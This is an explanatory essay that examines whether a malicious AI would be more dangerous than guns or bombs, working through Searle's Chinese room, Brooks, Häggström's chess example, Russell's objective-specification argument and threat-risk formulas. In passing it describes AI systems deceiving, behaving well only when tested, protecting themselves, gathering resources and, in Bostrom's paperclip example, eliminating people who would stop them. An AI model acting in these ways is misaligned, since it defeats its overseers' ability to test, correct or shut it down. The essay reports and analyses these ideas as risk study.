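# Would a malicious AI be more dangerous than conventional means of harm?

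## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks people use their minds for, such as holding a conversation, writing software or planning a journey. Researchers have argued since the early days of the field about whether such systems could cause great harm, and governments and AI companies joined the debate in the 2020s. Some sceptics argue that an AI program cannot be malicious because it has no real intelligence or feelings, and that anyone who wants to kill large numbers of people has easier ways to do it. The phrase "conventional means of harm" covers all of those ways, from guns and explosives to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it is broader than the military sense of "conventional".

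Most of the present debate concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known ones are general-purpose systems, meaning that they can do a wide range of tasks instead of one (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). An AI agent is such a model together with software that lets it act. This software supplies lasting memory, planning, tools, and the means to carry on through a long task (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026, *Intentionality is a Design Decision*). For example, a language model can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also open the airline's website, compare prices, buy the ticket, and rebook if the airline cancels.

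### The argument in steps

Sceptics rarely set out their whole case in order, partly because they tend to make it in newspapers and on social media. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild three other sceptical arguments as numbered premises so that readers can test each premise separately. The same treatment here gives:

1. A program has no genuine intelligence and no sentience (the capacity to feel).
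2. Whatever lacks genuine intelligence and sentience can have no malice and no agency of its own.
3. A person who wants mass harm has easier means than AI.
4. So a malicious AI adds little to the danger people already face.

The philosopher John Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks have argued for versions of the claims about minds in steps 1 and 2. The conclusion depends on excluding two possibilities. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to exclude an AI that tries to hurt people on its own initiative, and the claim about easier means in step 3 is meant to exclude a person who gains much by using AI.

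Each claim could be false while the others are true. If scientists proved that some language model feels pain, step 1 would be false, but a rifle would be as easy to buy as before. If AI made it simple for an amateur to grow a deadly virus, the claim about easier means would be in doubt, but that would not show whether the AI felt anything. If a program with no feelings can pursue a goal of its own, step 2 is false, but steps 1 and 3 are unaffected. In each case the argument would no longer support its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because AI might add little danger for some other reason.

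The argument also depends on two assumptions that its defenders seldom state. One is that an AI without malice cannot be dangerous by itself, although floods and runaway lorries are dangerous without malice. The other is that an attacker would use either AI or conventional weapons, but not both. If AI can help somebody build a weapon, then the weapon being deadlier than a chatbot is no longer a reason to worry less about the chatbot. Unstated assumptions are common in the wider debate about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the 1,943 conclusions.

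### What the words mean

"No genuine intelligence" can mean no understanding of what words and things mean, or it can mean no competence, the reliable ability to find a way to an end. A satnav has competence without understanding. It finds a good route across an unfamiliar city, often a better one than the driver would, without understanding what a city is or why anyone minds being late. The distinction matters because showing that programs understand nothing does not show that they are bad at anything.

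Consciousness means having any subjective experience. A person who wakes from dreamless sleep to the smell of coffee goes from having no experience to having some. Sentience is the narrower capacity to feel, for example, pain or pleasure. A cook who touches a hot pan feels pain, but there is no reason to think that a heat alarm feels anything when it reacts to the same heat.

Intent is a goal that steers behaviour towards an outcome. People often treat intending as the same thing as wanting, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes them using the example of exercise, which people often intend to do but do not want to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the same distinction, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman. On this account, a desire concerns a state that an agent may prefer, while an intention is a commitment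 to a course of action and narrows what the agent goes on to consider. Neither this definition of intent nor the first one mentions feeling.

If intent is defined without reference to feeling, experimenters can test for it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a procedure, which is roughly to guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes its behavior. For example, a user tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack, and it tells them to call an ambulance. The user then says that an ambulance is already on its way. If the model now gives different advice, it counts as having intended to get the user to call the ambulance. This standard is low enough that a thermostat nearly meets it, since it stops heating once the sun has warmed the room, so meeting it is not evidence of a mind.

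Chiappetta and Mahari require more, treating intent as a pattern of behaviour with five features: a stable purpose, foresight, self-started action, persistence over time, and coherence between means and ends. An evaluator would score each from 0 to 4 and take the average. Their worked example, an imaginary agent that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, scores about 3.0. They have not yet tried the method on real systems. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, and leaves open whether it really has them. Under such definitions, a program that feels nothing can still have intent. Someone who accepts step 2 must therefore mean something more than this by "agency", and must explain why the difference affects how dangerous an AI is.

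Malice is wanting harm for its own sake. A man who scratches his neighbour's car because he enjoys seeing the neighbour upset acts from malice. The neighbour could also get a repair bill without anyone acting from malice. A thief might break the car's window to reach a bag, which makes the damage a means, or a driver might scratch the car as a side effect of taking a tight parking space, knowing the doors may touch. The *Primer* notes that agents need not intend every side effect they expect.

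### What could settle each step

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five kinds: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. This is useful because disagreements over different kinds of premise need different responses. People can use data to correct a factual mistake, wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and do research to narrow a causal dispute. If they differ over definitions or values, they have to translate or negotiate.

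Step 1 mixes several of these. Tests of what programs can do will show whether they are competent, which is a question of fact. Whether they understand depends largely on what counts as understanding, so it is a philosophical question. Whether they feel is presumably also a question of fact, but the field has no generally accepted test for it.

Step 2 is partly a definition of agency and partly a causal claim that harmful goal-seeking needs feeling behind it. One clear case of an unfeeling system steadily pursuing a harmful goal would refute the causal claim, but no experiment could refute the definition. Even *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), which strongly advocates machines without experience, does not go as far as step 2. It argues that provably non-conscious AI would lower the risk of human extinction, but grants that such a system might still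 deceive people undetected or learn to cheat its training.

The evidence for step 3 is more ordinary: the record of past attacks, the cost and difficulty of each weapon, and trials that compare people working with AI to people working without it. Step 3 also involves a forecast, because "easier than AI" can be true of one year's systems and false of the next year's. The conclusion contains a value judgement, since people who agree on every number may still disagree about how much added danger counts as "little".

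Koçak and colleagues studied podcast debates between opposing experts on existential risk. They found that 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the speakers resolved the others) were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts and only 19.0% about current facts. The figures cover one podcast's guests, and language models did the classifying, but they suggest that causal claims, such as the one in step 2, deserve more scrutiny than they usually get.

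### Three things called "malicious AI"

The phrase covers three cases, and the argument fares differently in each.

The simplest case is a malicious person using an AI, such as a would-be poisoner who asks an ordinary language model for help. Because the malice comes from the person, it doesn't matter whether the model has a mind. Only the claim about easier means of harm applies here.

In the opposite case, an AI has harmful goals that nobody intended. The cause is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its developers or users meant it to have. Such a system may not be malicious in the strict sense, which is a reason to use the word carefully. The claim that attackers have easier means doesn't apply here, because no attacker chose the AI over a bomb.

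An AI that somebody has made to pursue harm falls between the two. An example is an agent ordered to attack hospital computers and to keep going without its maker's involvement. Because the system continues an attack that a malicious person began, both halves of the argument apply, one to the maker's choice of weapon and the other to what the system does afterwards.

Published schemes tend to have only two categories for these cases. Swoboda and colleagues separate accidents and misuse by malicious people from AI that pursues goals against human interests. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 separates malicious use from malfunctions (its third category, systemic risks, covers such things as jobs). The malfunctions include a possible loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals,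 describes as an AI system operating beyond anyone's control. An AI that someone deliberately makes harmful fits neither category well. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, nevertheless treats it as the strongest argument against the sceptics, because any one accidental path to a dangerous AI might be blocked, but nothing seems able to stop a person who builds one on purpose. That is a good argument that a malicious AI could exist, but it leaves open whether its maker would do more damage with it than with a lorry full of explosives, which is the comparison made in step 3.

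### More dangerous by which measure?

"More dangerous" is a comparison, and its result can change with the measure. A rifle and a nuclear warhead are enough to show it.

| Measure | Rifle | Nuclear warhead | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case from one attack | Dozens of deaths | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Warhead |
| Expected deaths per year | Many small attacks, almost certain to happen | One huge attack, unlikely in any given year | Depends on the odds |
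| People able to use it | Many millions | The governments of nine states | Rifle |
| Ease of defence during an attack | Walls, body armour and police all help | Very little stops it in flight | Warhead |

Expected deaths are the sum of each possible event's probability times the deaths it would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that rifles kill 10,000 people a year and a nuclear warhead would kill 500,000 if it went off. A 1% yearly chance of detonation gives 5,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than rifles cause, while a 5% chance gives 25,000, which is more. The two are equal at 2%, and nobody can measure the yearly chance of a nuclear detonation precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. The probabilities are even harder to estimate for AI, because they depend on what future systems can do and on what people, or the systems themselves, will aim to do.

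A sceptic who points out that guns are easy to get is ranking dangers by how many people could cause harm, while a researcher who warns that AI might end humanity is ranking them by the worst case. Both can be right, though they often argue as if only one could be. Swoboda and colleagues show that writers on both sides also switch between "catastrophic" and "existential" as if the words meant the same thing. A catastrophe kills very many people but extinction kills everyone, so evidence that a technology could cause a catastrophe is not evidence that it could cause extinction.

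In the conclusion, "adds" refers to the difference AI makes compared with a world that has every other weapon but no AI. AI therefore adds every death in a plot that would have failed without it, but none in a plot that would have killed the same number of people anyway.

### Two familiar objections in one

Yampolskiy's survey lists about three dozen objections to taking AI risk seriously, under six headings. It places "AI Can't be Conscious" among the technical objections and "Something Else is More Important" among those about priorities. The four-step argument combines these two objections.

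Step 2 is nearly word for word one of the objections that Yampolskiy lists for later study, that AI is just a tool, which "can't generate its own goals because it is not conscious". Step 3 is a looser match for the objection that something else matters more. People who raise that objection usually have climate change, pandemics or social injustice in mind, and their point concerns where society should direct its money and attention, while step 3 concerns which weapon an attacker would pick. Yampolskiy's reply on consciousness, that the risk never depended on a system's having experiences, does address step 2. The reply on priorities is that a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might solve the other problems too. Even if true, this doesn't address step 3, because it doesn't show whether a rifle would serve a murderer better than AI.

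A third entry, "Malevolent AI is not worse than Malevolent Humans", comes closest to the conclusion. Yampolskiy takes it from *The Myth Of AI* by the computer scientist Lanier (2014), who imagines a cheap assassination drone that anyone can print at home. Swarms of them are released by teenagers or terrorists in one version and by an AI in another. Lanier thinks it hardly matters which, because the problem is the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world. But Lanier assumes equal harm from the start by having the AI do "exactly the same thing" as the people. Lanier also assumed that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack. Yampolskiy replies that a more capable AI could do more harm than human enemies, would be harder to defeat, and might find methods that no person would think of. That is plausible for a system with such abilities, but Yampolskiy does not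 try to show that one exists.

In the successor survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the objections by the mistake they see in them. They put the consciousness objection, with its picture of software as "cogs and springs", in a chapter on the belief that humans will stay in control or are themselves the real danger. "Something Else Takes Priority" again has its own chapter. Both surveys treat the sceptics as people to correct, and in the earlier one Yampolskiy declares an interest as an AI safety researcher. The surveys are better guides to which objections people raise than to how strong those objections are.

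## Does a machine need a mind to be dangerous?

John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy at Berkeley, gave the fullest defence of steps 1 and 2. He argued for decades that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and in 2014 he applied that view to the question of danger. His essay "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, 9 October) reviewed *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy us. Searle replied that this was "not a real danger", because such machines would have no motives. His reply depends on a thought experiment he published in 1980.

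### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols across batches by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, or that they read what he passes back as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he has not understood a word.

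Searle had in mind a real program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about stories set in restaurants, including questions whose answers the story left out. If a customer in the story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer, as a person would, that he did not eat it. Searle could give the same answer in Chinese without knowing that the story had a hamburger in it. He has everything that the computer gets from its program and he understands nothing, so he concludes that the program cannot be what gives anyone understanding.

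Some researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics can say that the man's head now holds two sets of abilities, only one of which he can report on in English. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts Searle's argument among the best known in recent philosophy. The question of danger may not depend on settling it, because the most important replies would work even if Searle were right about the room.

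In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering the biologist John Maynard Smith, Searle said he had shown only that running a program does not by itself guarantee a mind. He denied having shown that a computer can't be conscious, though people often suppose he claimed that. When Almond (2009) interviewed him, he said that nothing in logic or philosophy rules out an artificial brain that causes consciousness, just as nothing ruled out an artificial heart that pumps blood.

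Searle does rule out getting a mind merely by simulating one. He told Almond that a computer could model the digestion of a pizza down to the last molecule, but nobody would then try to feed it a pizza. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes a passage from the 2014 review in which he makes a further point about computation itself. He argues that a person adding 2 and 2 is calculating whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator only undergoes a series of electrical changes, which count as arithmetic because people read them that way. Searle calls such features "observer relative". The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives money as another example, because a banknote is worth something only while people treat it as money, whereas a mountain would be there without us.

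### From no mind to no danger

Searle's argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

1. To set out to destroy us, a superintelligent computer would need a malicious motive.
2. That motive would have to be real, and not just something that people read into the machine.
3. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
4. Running a program does not make a machine conscious.
5. So computers that merely run programs will not set out to destroy us.

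MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes the key passages from Searle at length. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks that Searle dismisses, so it is hardly neutral. Searle writes that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He says the same of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, Deep Blue did not literally play chess because, unlike Kasparov, it was not aware that it was playing or that a knight was threatening its queen.

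Searle concedes that it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". He denies only that computers would do it out of their own beliefs and desires. His argument doesn't make a malicious person who uses AI any less dangerous, and his supporters tend to say so. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, recommends worrying about what people do, including with their tools.

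Levine also gives the clearest version of the intuition behind the argument. An animal's nervous system both processes information and produces feelings such as desire and suffering. Engineers have built machines that process information, often better than brains do, but none that feel anything. More processing doesn't seem to produce feeling automatically, since a mouse can be afraid and a laptop apparently can't. A computer therefore wants nothing, and Levine concludes that people have no more reason to expect it to rebel than to expect furniture to.

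This is a good reason to doubt that laptops have feelings, but the comparison with furniture is weaker. Unlike a table, a chess computer responds to its opponent's moves in ways that make the opponent lose. Anyone predicting the result of a game should take that into account, whether or not the computer wants to win.

### Brooks and the robot vacuum cleaner

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, reached a similar conclusion a month after Searle, for a different reason. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax, arguing that people who fear malevolent AI have mistaken real progress in one branch of the field for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence", which is enormously harder.

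Brooks drew his evidence from machines he knew well. Software of the time could sort pictures into cats and not-cats, but it couldn't recognize that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals or wants. The Roomba, perhaps the robot with the most will of its own at the time, could navigate around rearranged furniture, avoid falling downstairs, and circle over patches where it detected dirt rattling in the airflow. But it didn't distinguish people from other obstacles and had no concept of a house. A successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks wrote that with spectacular luck, thirty years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", but he thought a successfully malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

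Apart from the word "sentient", nearly everything on this list is an ability. Brooks is forecasting what machines will be able to do, whereas Searle would say the same of a machine with every ability on the list. Part of Brooks's forecast has turned out to be wrong. Language models can now explain how cats differ from salamanders, and what would follow if some belief about them were false. Searle would deny that the models understand these explanations, but the practical ability to give them took about a decade to develop. Physical skill has lagged. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the latest AI100 report, part of a long-running expert study of the field, lists AI with a body among its open grand challenges.

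Brooks's confidence that human-level AI was centuries away was odd even in 2014. He himself cited a study of 95 predictions about such AI, which had found experts no better than amateurs, as evidence that everyone is guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in a comment reproduced by MIRI that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction.

### Replies that leave the mind out

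In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) says that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were conscious. Hibbard expects far greater danger from computers that run the world economy and keep everyone company. Such a computer might, for example, win people's approval by changing the people instead of doing what they approve of.

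Hibbard is less fair to Searle when he quotes him as writing that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". That sounds absurd if the behaviour is a car driving into a crowd, but Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain. He meant that lifelike behaviour would not show that the builders had succeeded, which is consistent with his other views. The main objection still holds, because Searle himself accepts that an unconscious computer can fly an aeroplane, and such a computer could also crash one.

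Still, a defender of step 2 can accept all of this and agree that mindless things kill people. In *Nature*, the psychologist Jim Davies gives viruses as an example, and floods are another. A malicious enemy is worse than a flood because it looks for weaknesses in our defences. Answering the defender therefore requires an example of a mindless system that finds its own means to an end, and Häggström gives one in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*.

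Häggström, a mathematician, does not find Searle's Chinese room argument convincing but grants it for the sake of argument. Searle has accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate everything a person outwardly does. Suppose someone makes such a duplicate of a football fan, and Searle is right that it has no consciousness, beliefs or desires. It must still have internal structures that guide its actions as beliefs and desires guide the fan's, or it would behave differently. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, borrowing the prefix from the philosopher Todd Moody. The z stands for "zombie", the philosophical term for something that acts like a person but has no experience. The fan can come to want Manchester United to win the league, so the duplicate can come to z-want it. People can also come to want to wipe out humanity, so a duplicate of such a person could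 come to z-want that.

Copying a whole brain is a long way off, so Häggström turns to chess. A chess program looks ahead along possible lines of play and scores the position at the end of each. The score depends on many adjustable numbers, such as the value of a certain pawn structure. The program plays a great many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the numbers that seem to win. As a result, it may come to give a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with two rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It then tends to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to and perhaps none knew that it was a good idea. The program has formed a z-desire to double its rooks, and it is no easier to beat because this is a z-desire rather than a desire.

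Häggström then turns to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips. The machine predicts that people would try to stop it from turning everything into paperclips, so it forms a z-desire to get rid of those people. If a chess program can acquire a new aim without consciousness, Häggström asks, why couldn't this machine?

Lack of consciousness would not stop the chess program from pursuing its new aim, and that is enough for Häggström's argument against Searle. But that aim concerns pieces on a board, and the program cannot represent the people who might switch it off. The example therefore does not show whether any AI could carry out a plan against humanity, or how likely an AI would be to form one.

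Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written a standard textbook on AI, explains where the harm could come from if not from hatred. In a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes, he says that his main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision is one that scores well on an objective which people have specified, and people are bad at specifying everything they care about. (He adds that a capable system will tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.)

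Russell argues that a system whose objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls will often push the other variables to extreme values. Suppose a haulage firm uses software to plan a driver's day and asks it for as many deliveries as possible. The driver makes two deliveries per hour of driving, and the hours of driving and rest add up to 24. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1, because the objective includes driving but not rest. Every hour of rest means two fewer deliveries, so the plan that best meets the objective is 48 deliveries and no rest. No malice towards the driver is needed to produce this plan. But if rest took no time away from driving, the software would have no reason to cut it.

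In practice a manager would notice this plan and reject it, but managers do not always get the chance to step in. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. MIRI uses the case to show that code can do serious damage without malice. The case does show that, but the software did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, as people fear a more capable system would.

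Bostrom tried from the start to keep consciousness out of the argument. He writes that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like to the person seeing it. In a note, he adds that he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), but that the question seems irrelevant to his book. Searle's review mentions neither passage, according to MIRI. The omission is serious because Searle says Bostrom fears malicious machines, while Bostrom's paperclip machine has no malice.

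The philosopher David Chalmers made the same argument before Bostrom's book came out. A reader commenting on Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online forum post, quotes his proposal to define intelligence, for this purpose, purely by what a system does. Chalmers argues that a machine that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is "truly" intelligent, and that using a different word for this ability would not change the prediction.

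### Does Searle have an answer?

In the review, Searle anticipates the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. He agrees that it is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, but says a malicious superintelligence is different because its malice has to be real.

Searle's Chinese room does not show that a machine needs real malice to be dangerous. If Searle means that a machine without real malice should not be called malicious, he is right by definition, but that makes nobody safer. For the missing malice to make the machine less dangerous, it would have to prevent the machine from doing what a malicious one would do. The thought experiment cannot support that claim, because it assumes that the man in the room, who does not understand Chinese, gives answers as good as a native speaker's. If his lack of understanding changed the answers, the people outside would notice, and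 Searle would have no argument against judging minds by behaviour.

Searle might find some support in his interview with Almond, where he says that animals need consciousness to feed, fight, flee and reproduce. If the same were true of machines, an unconscious one could not fight. But in the same answer he says that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being with "no mental life at all", even if building one proved impossible in practice. His remark about animals therefore describes how evolution produced this behaviour, and engineers may produce it differently. Searle could still predict that they won't manage it without consciousness, but that would be a forecast about capability, much like Brooks's, and the Chinese room argument doesn't support it.

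Searle's point that computation is observer relative does not help him either. Even if a missile's guidance computer computes only in the sense that people interpret its circuits that way, the electrical changes are still real, as Searle insists, and so is the movement of the fins. He gives a better example when he tells Almond that it is observer relative whether the object in his hand is a knife or a paperweight, since the object can cut either way.

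That leaves the simulated rainstorm, which I think most people find the hardest part of Searle's case to shake off.

A simulated storm leaves everyone dry because the computer produces no water. But a computer that simulates a chess player produces actual moves, and the moves are what matter to the opponent. The same is true whenever the product is information, such as an email, a bank transfer or an order to a machine. Searle's own example of an artificial heart supports this. The Hedgehog Review notes that an artificial heart copies only some features of a real one, since it pumps blood but presumably does not skip a beat in terror. Pumping is the feature a patient needs, and someone threatened by a dangerous machine likewise has much more reason to care whether it can plan than whether it feels anything while planning.

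Searle concedes that robots could kill everyone in sight if a person programmed them to. But a person might also tell a machine to win a war and leave the details to it, or tell it to make paperclips without ever thinking about killing. With each example the programmer specifies less and the machine works out more, just as Häggström's chess program worked out where to put its rooks. None of these cases requires the machine to be conscious. If Searle counts them all as programming, because a machine has no initiative of its own, then it will remain true that computers never kill people "all by themselves", no matter how many people they kill.

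So the argument is about how to describe a dangerous machine, and it gives no reason to expect less danger. It is useful, though, for judging what machines say about themselves. Searle remarks to Almond that he could program his computer to shout "I think therefore I am". Likewise, a chatbot's announcement that it hates humanity is very little evidence that it does, and people who worry about AI should not base their case on such statements.

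### Where consciousness could still matter

Danger does not require consciousness, but consciousness could still affect how dangerous a system is. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and consciousness as separate scales, and argues that existential risk rises with intelligence alone. If an existing AI became conscious and nothing else about it changed, it would have the same abilities as before, and it is hard to see why it would suddenly threaten anyone.

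The wand example shows less than it seems to, because VanRullen stipulates that the wand leaves abilities unchanged. VanRullen also quotes a similar thought experiment by Russell, which has the same limit. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that running it also creates consciousness would not change your prediction, but this is because you already know what the program will do. Nobody can predict how a large AI system will behave from its code, so learning that it was conscious could still be a clue to how it would act.

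"Self-aware" can mean several things. VanRullen is concerned with felt experience, which he distinguishes from using information to guide action and from a system's ability to refer to itself. A language model writes "I" because its training rewards it for doing so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists situational awareness, deception and power-seeking among the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. Situational awareness usually means that a system has, and can use, information about itself and its situation. A system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests, and it could do so without feeling anything. The paper also defines deception without reference to feeling, as a mismatch between what a system internally represents and what it outputs. Headlines about machines "becoming self-aware" tend to conflate these abilities with experience.

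No one knows whether any AI has experiences. According to *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. Theories of consciousness are also hard to apply to AI. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. VanRullen takes it to imply that neural networks on ordinary chips are not conscious, while *AI and Consciousness* takes it to imply that some current systems are slightly conscious. Settling the question might take a long time, and Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) warns that treating consciousness as the threshold for real danger could delay action on harms already under way.

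**Capabilities that need consciousness.** 

If some abilities depended on consciousness, there would be a limit to what an unconscious machine could do. VanRullen calls this "conscious supremacy", adapting a term from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. Candidates for such abilities include forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking, and slow, deliberate reasoning. Companies pursuing them would then have to build consciousness into their systems, knowingly or not, and consciousness and danger would increase together. Conscious supremacy would also give Searle's conclusion its best support, because programs that could never be conscious could never become capable enough to threaten humanity. But whenever a program does show one of these abilities, either the ability did not need consciousness or the program has it, and both results count against Searle. Davies adds that even if consciousness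 is vital to human intelligence, it may not be vital to every possible kind.

**Empathy and cruelty.** Consciousness might also make an AI safer. Davies points out that affective empathy, or feeling the emotion one sees in someone else, helps restrain people from doing wrong. A machine that feels nothing lacks this restraint. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without this capacity "sociopaths", and at least two companies aim to develop artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk. But humans are conscious and still built nuclear arsenals. VanRullen accepts that consciousness would not be enough for empathy, which might also need something like a human body. And if Searle is right that real malice requires consciousness, a machine that became capable of compassion would also become capable of cruelty.

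A conscious AI that people treated as a mindless tool might suffer, and VanRullen suggests that it could turn on them because of the mistreatment. This is possible, but a system that had learned from human writing how wronged people behave might act on what Häggström would call a z-grievance, without suffering at all. The opposite mistake seems a more immediate danger. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious might harm themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests. That danger comes from people's beliefs about the machine and doesn't require it to be conscious.

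Searle wrote in 1980 that "our tools are extensions of our purposes". If AI systems are only tools, blame for what they do falls on people or on nobody. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and assign misalignment to the AI system itself. They mean causal responsibility, in the sense that faulty brakes can be responsible for a crash. Identifying the cause helps to show where to intervene. A conscious system that understood what it was doing might also deserve some of the moral blame. That would not change how many people it had hurt, but it could affect how carefully people build the next one. A company that could persuade a court that its AI had acted of its own accord would have less reason to test it before release.

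## How do capability and intent combine into a threat?

Searle argued that AI is not dangerous because it has no motives, and a formula used by security analysts seems to support him. They treat a threat as an actor's capability multiplied by its intent, so an actor with no intent poses no threat, however capable it is. If programs cannot intend anything, the formula appears to imply that no program is a threat.

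### A formula from the Cold War

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

A government can therefore stop feeling threatened if its rival loses either the weapons or the wish to use them. Singer wanted to move the weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Governments never did this, and Greenhough argues that the threat fell to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. "Zero" overstates the drop, since Russia inherited thousands of nuclear warheads. Other governments had lowered their estimate of Moscow's intent, and they have since raised it.

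Analysts who use the formula today usually drop the word "estimated". The word matters because a government can wrongly estimate that an enemy's intent is zero.

The formula also doesn't require feelings. Singer applied it to states, which have no feelings, although their officials do. Analysts estimate a state's intent to predict what it will do. They could do the same for Häggström's chess program, since intent is zero only for a system that pursues no goals.

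### From threat to risk

A capable and determined burglar threatens every house in a street, but the risk is greatest at the house with no locks and a safe full of cash. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses Singer's formula for the burglar and a second formula that brings in the locks and the cash:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat do damage, and consequence means the damage. In one of the report's examples, polio still exists, but vaccination has made far fewer people vulnerable to it, so the risk has fallen steeply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, paid for the report, but the formula is much older than the debate about AI. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a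 version of it was used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that most of that literature uses the same three factors.

The *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010), the US Department of Homeland Security's official glossary, distinguishes an adversary from a threat. An adversary may have the intent to do harm but lack the capability, while a threat has both. The glossary calls risk a "function" of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but does not specify how to combine them.

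The usual approach is to multiply, and RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, explains why in its monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk*. It defines threat as the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way within a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the average amount of damage when it does. Each factor after the first assumes that the previous event has happened, so multiplying them follows from the rules of probability.

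RAND compares a hotel with a fortified military base. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each has a 2% chance of a car-bomb attack in a given year, and a bomb that gets through kills 40 people on average. If half of such attacks on the hotel would get through, the expected deaths are 0.02 × 0.5 × 40, or 0.4 a year. If the base would stop nine in ten, its expected deaths are 0.08 a year. Adding the factors would make no sense, because a crowded hotel that nobody will ever attack would still get a high score.

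Multiplying capability by intent, as Singer's formula does, is harder to justify because intent has no unit of measurement. An analyst who scores one group's intent at 4 and another's at 2 has not shown that the first is twice as likely to attack. The formula is reliable mainly when either capability or intent is zero, which makes the threat zero too.

### When the attacker reads the risk assessment

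In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects that the longer formula uses subjective numbers and ignores correlations between the factors, and that intelligent attackers adapt to what defenders do.

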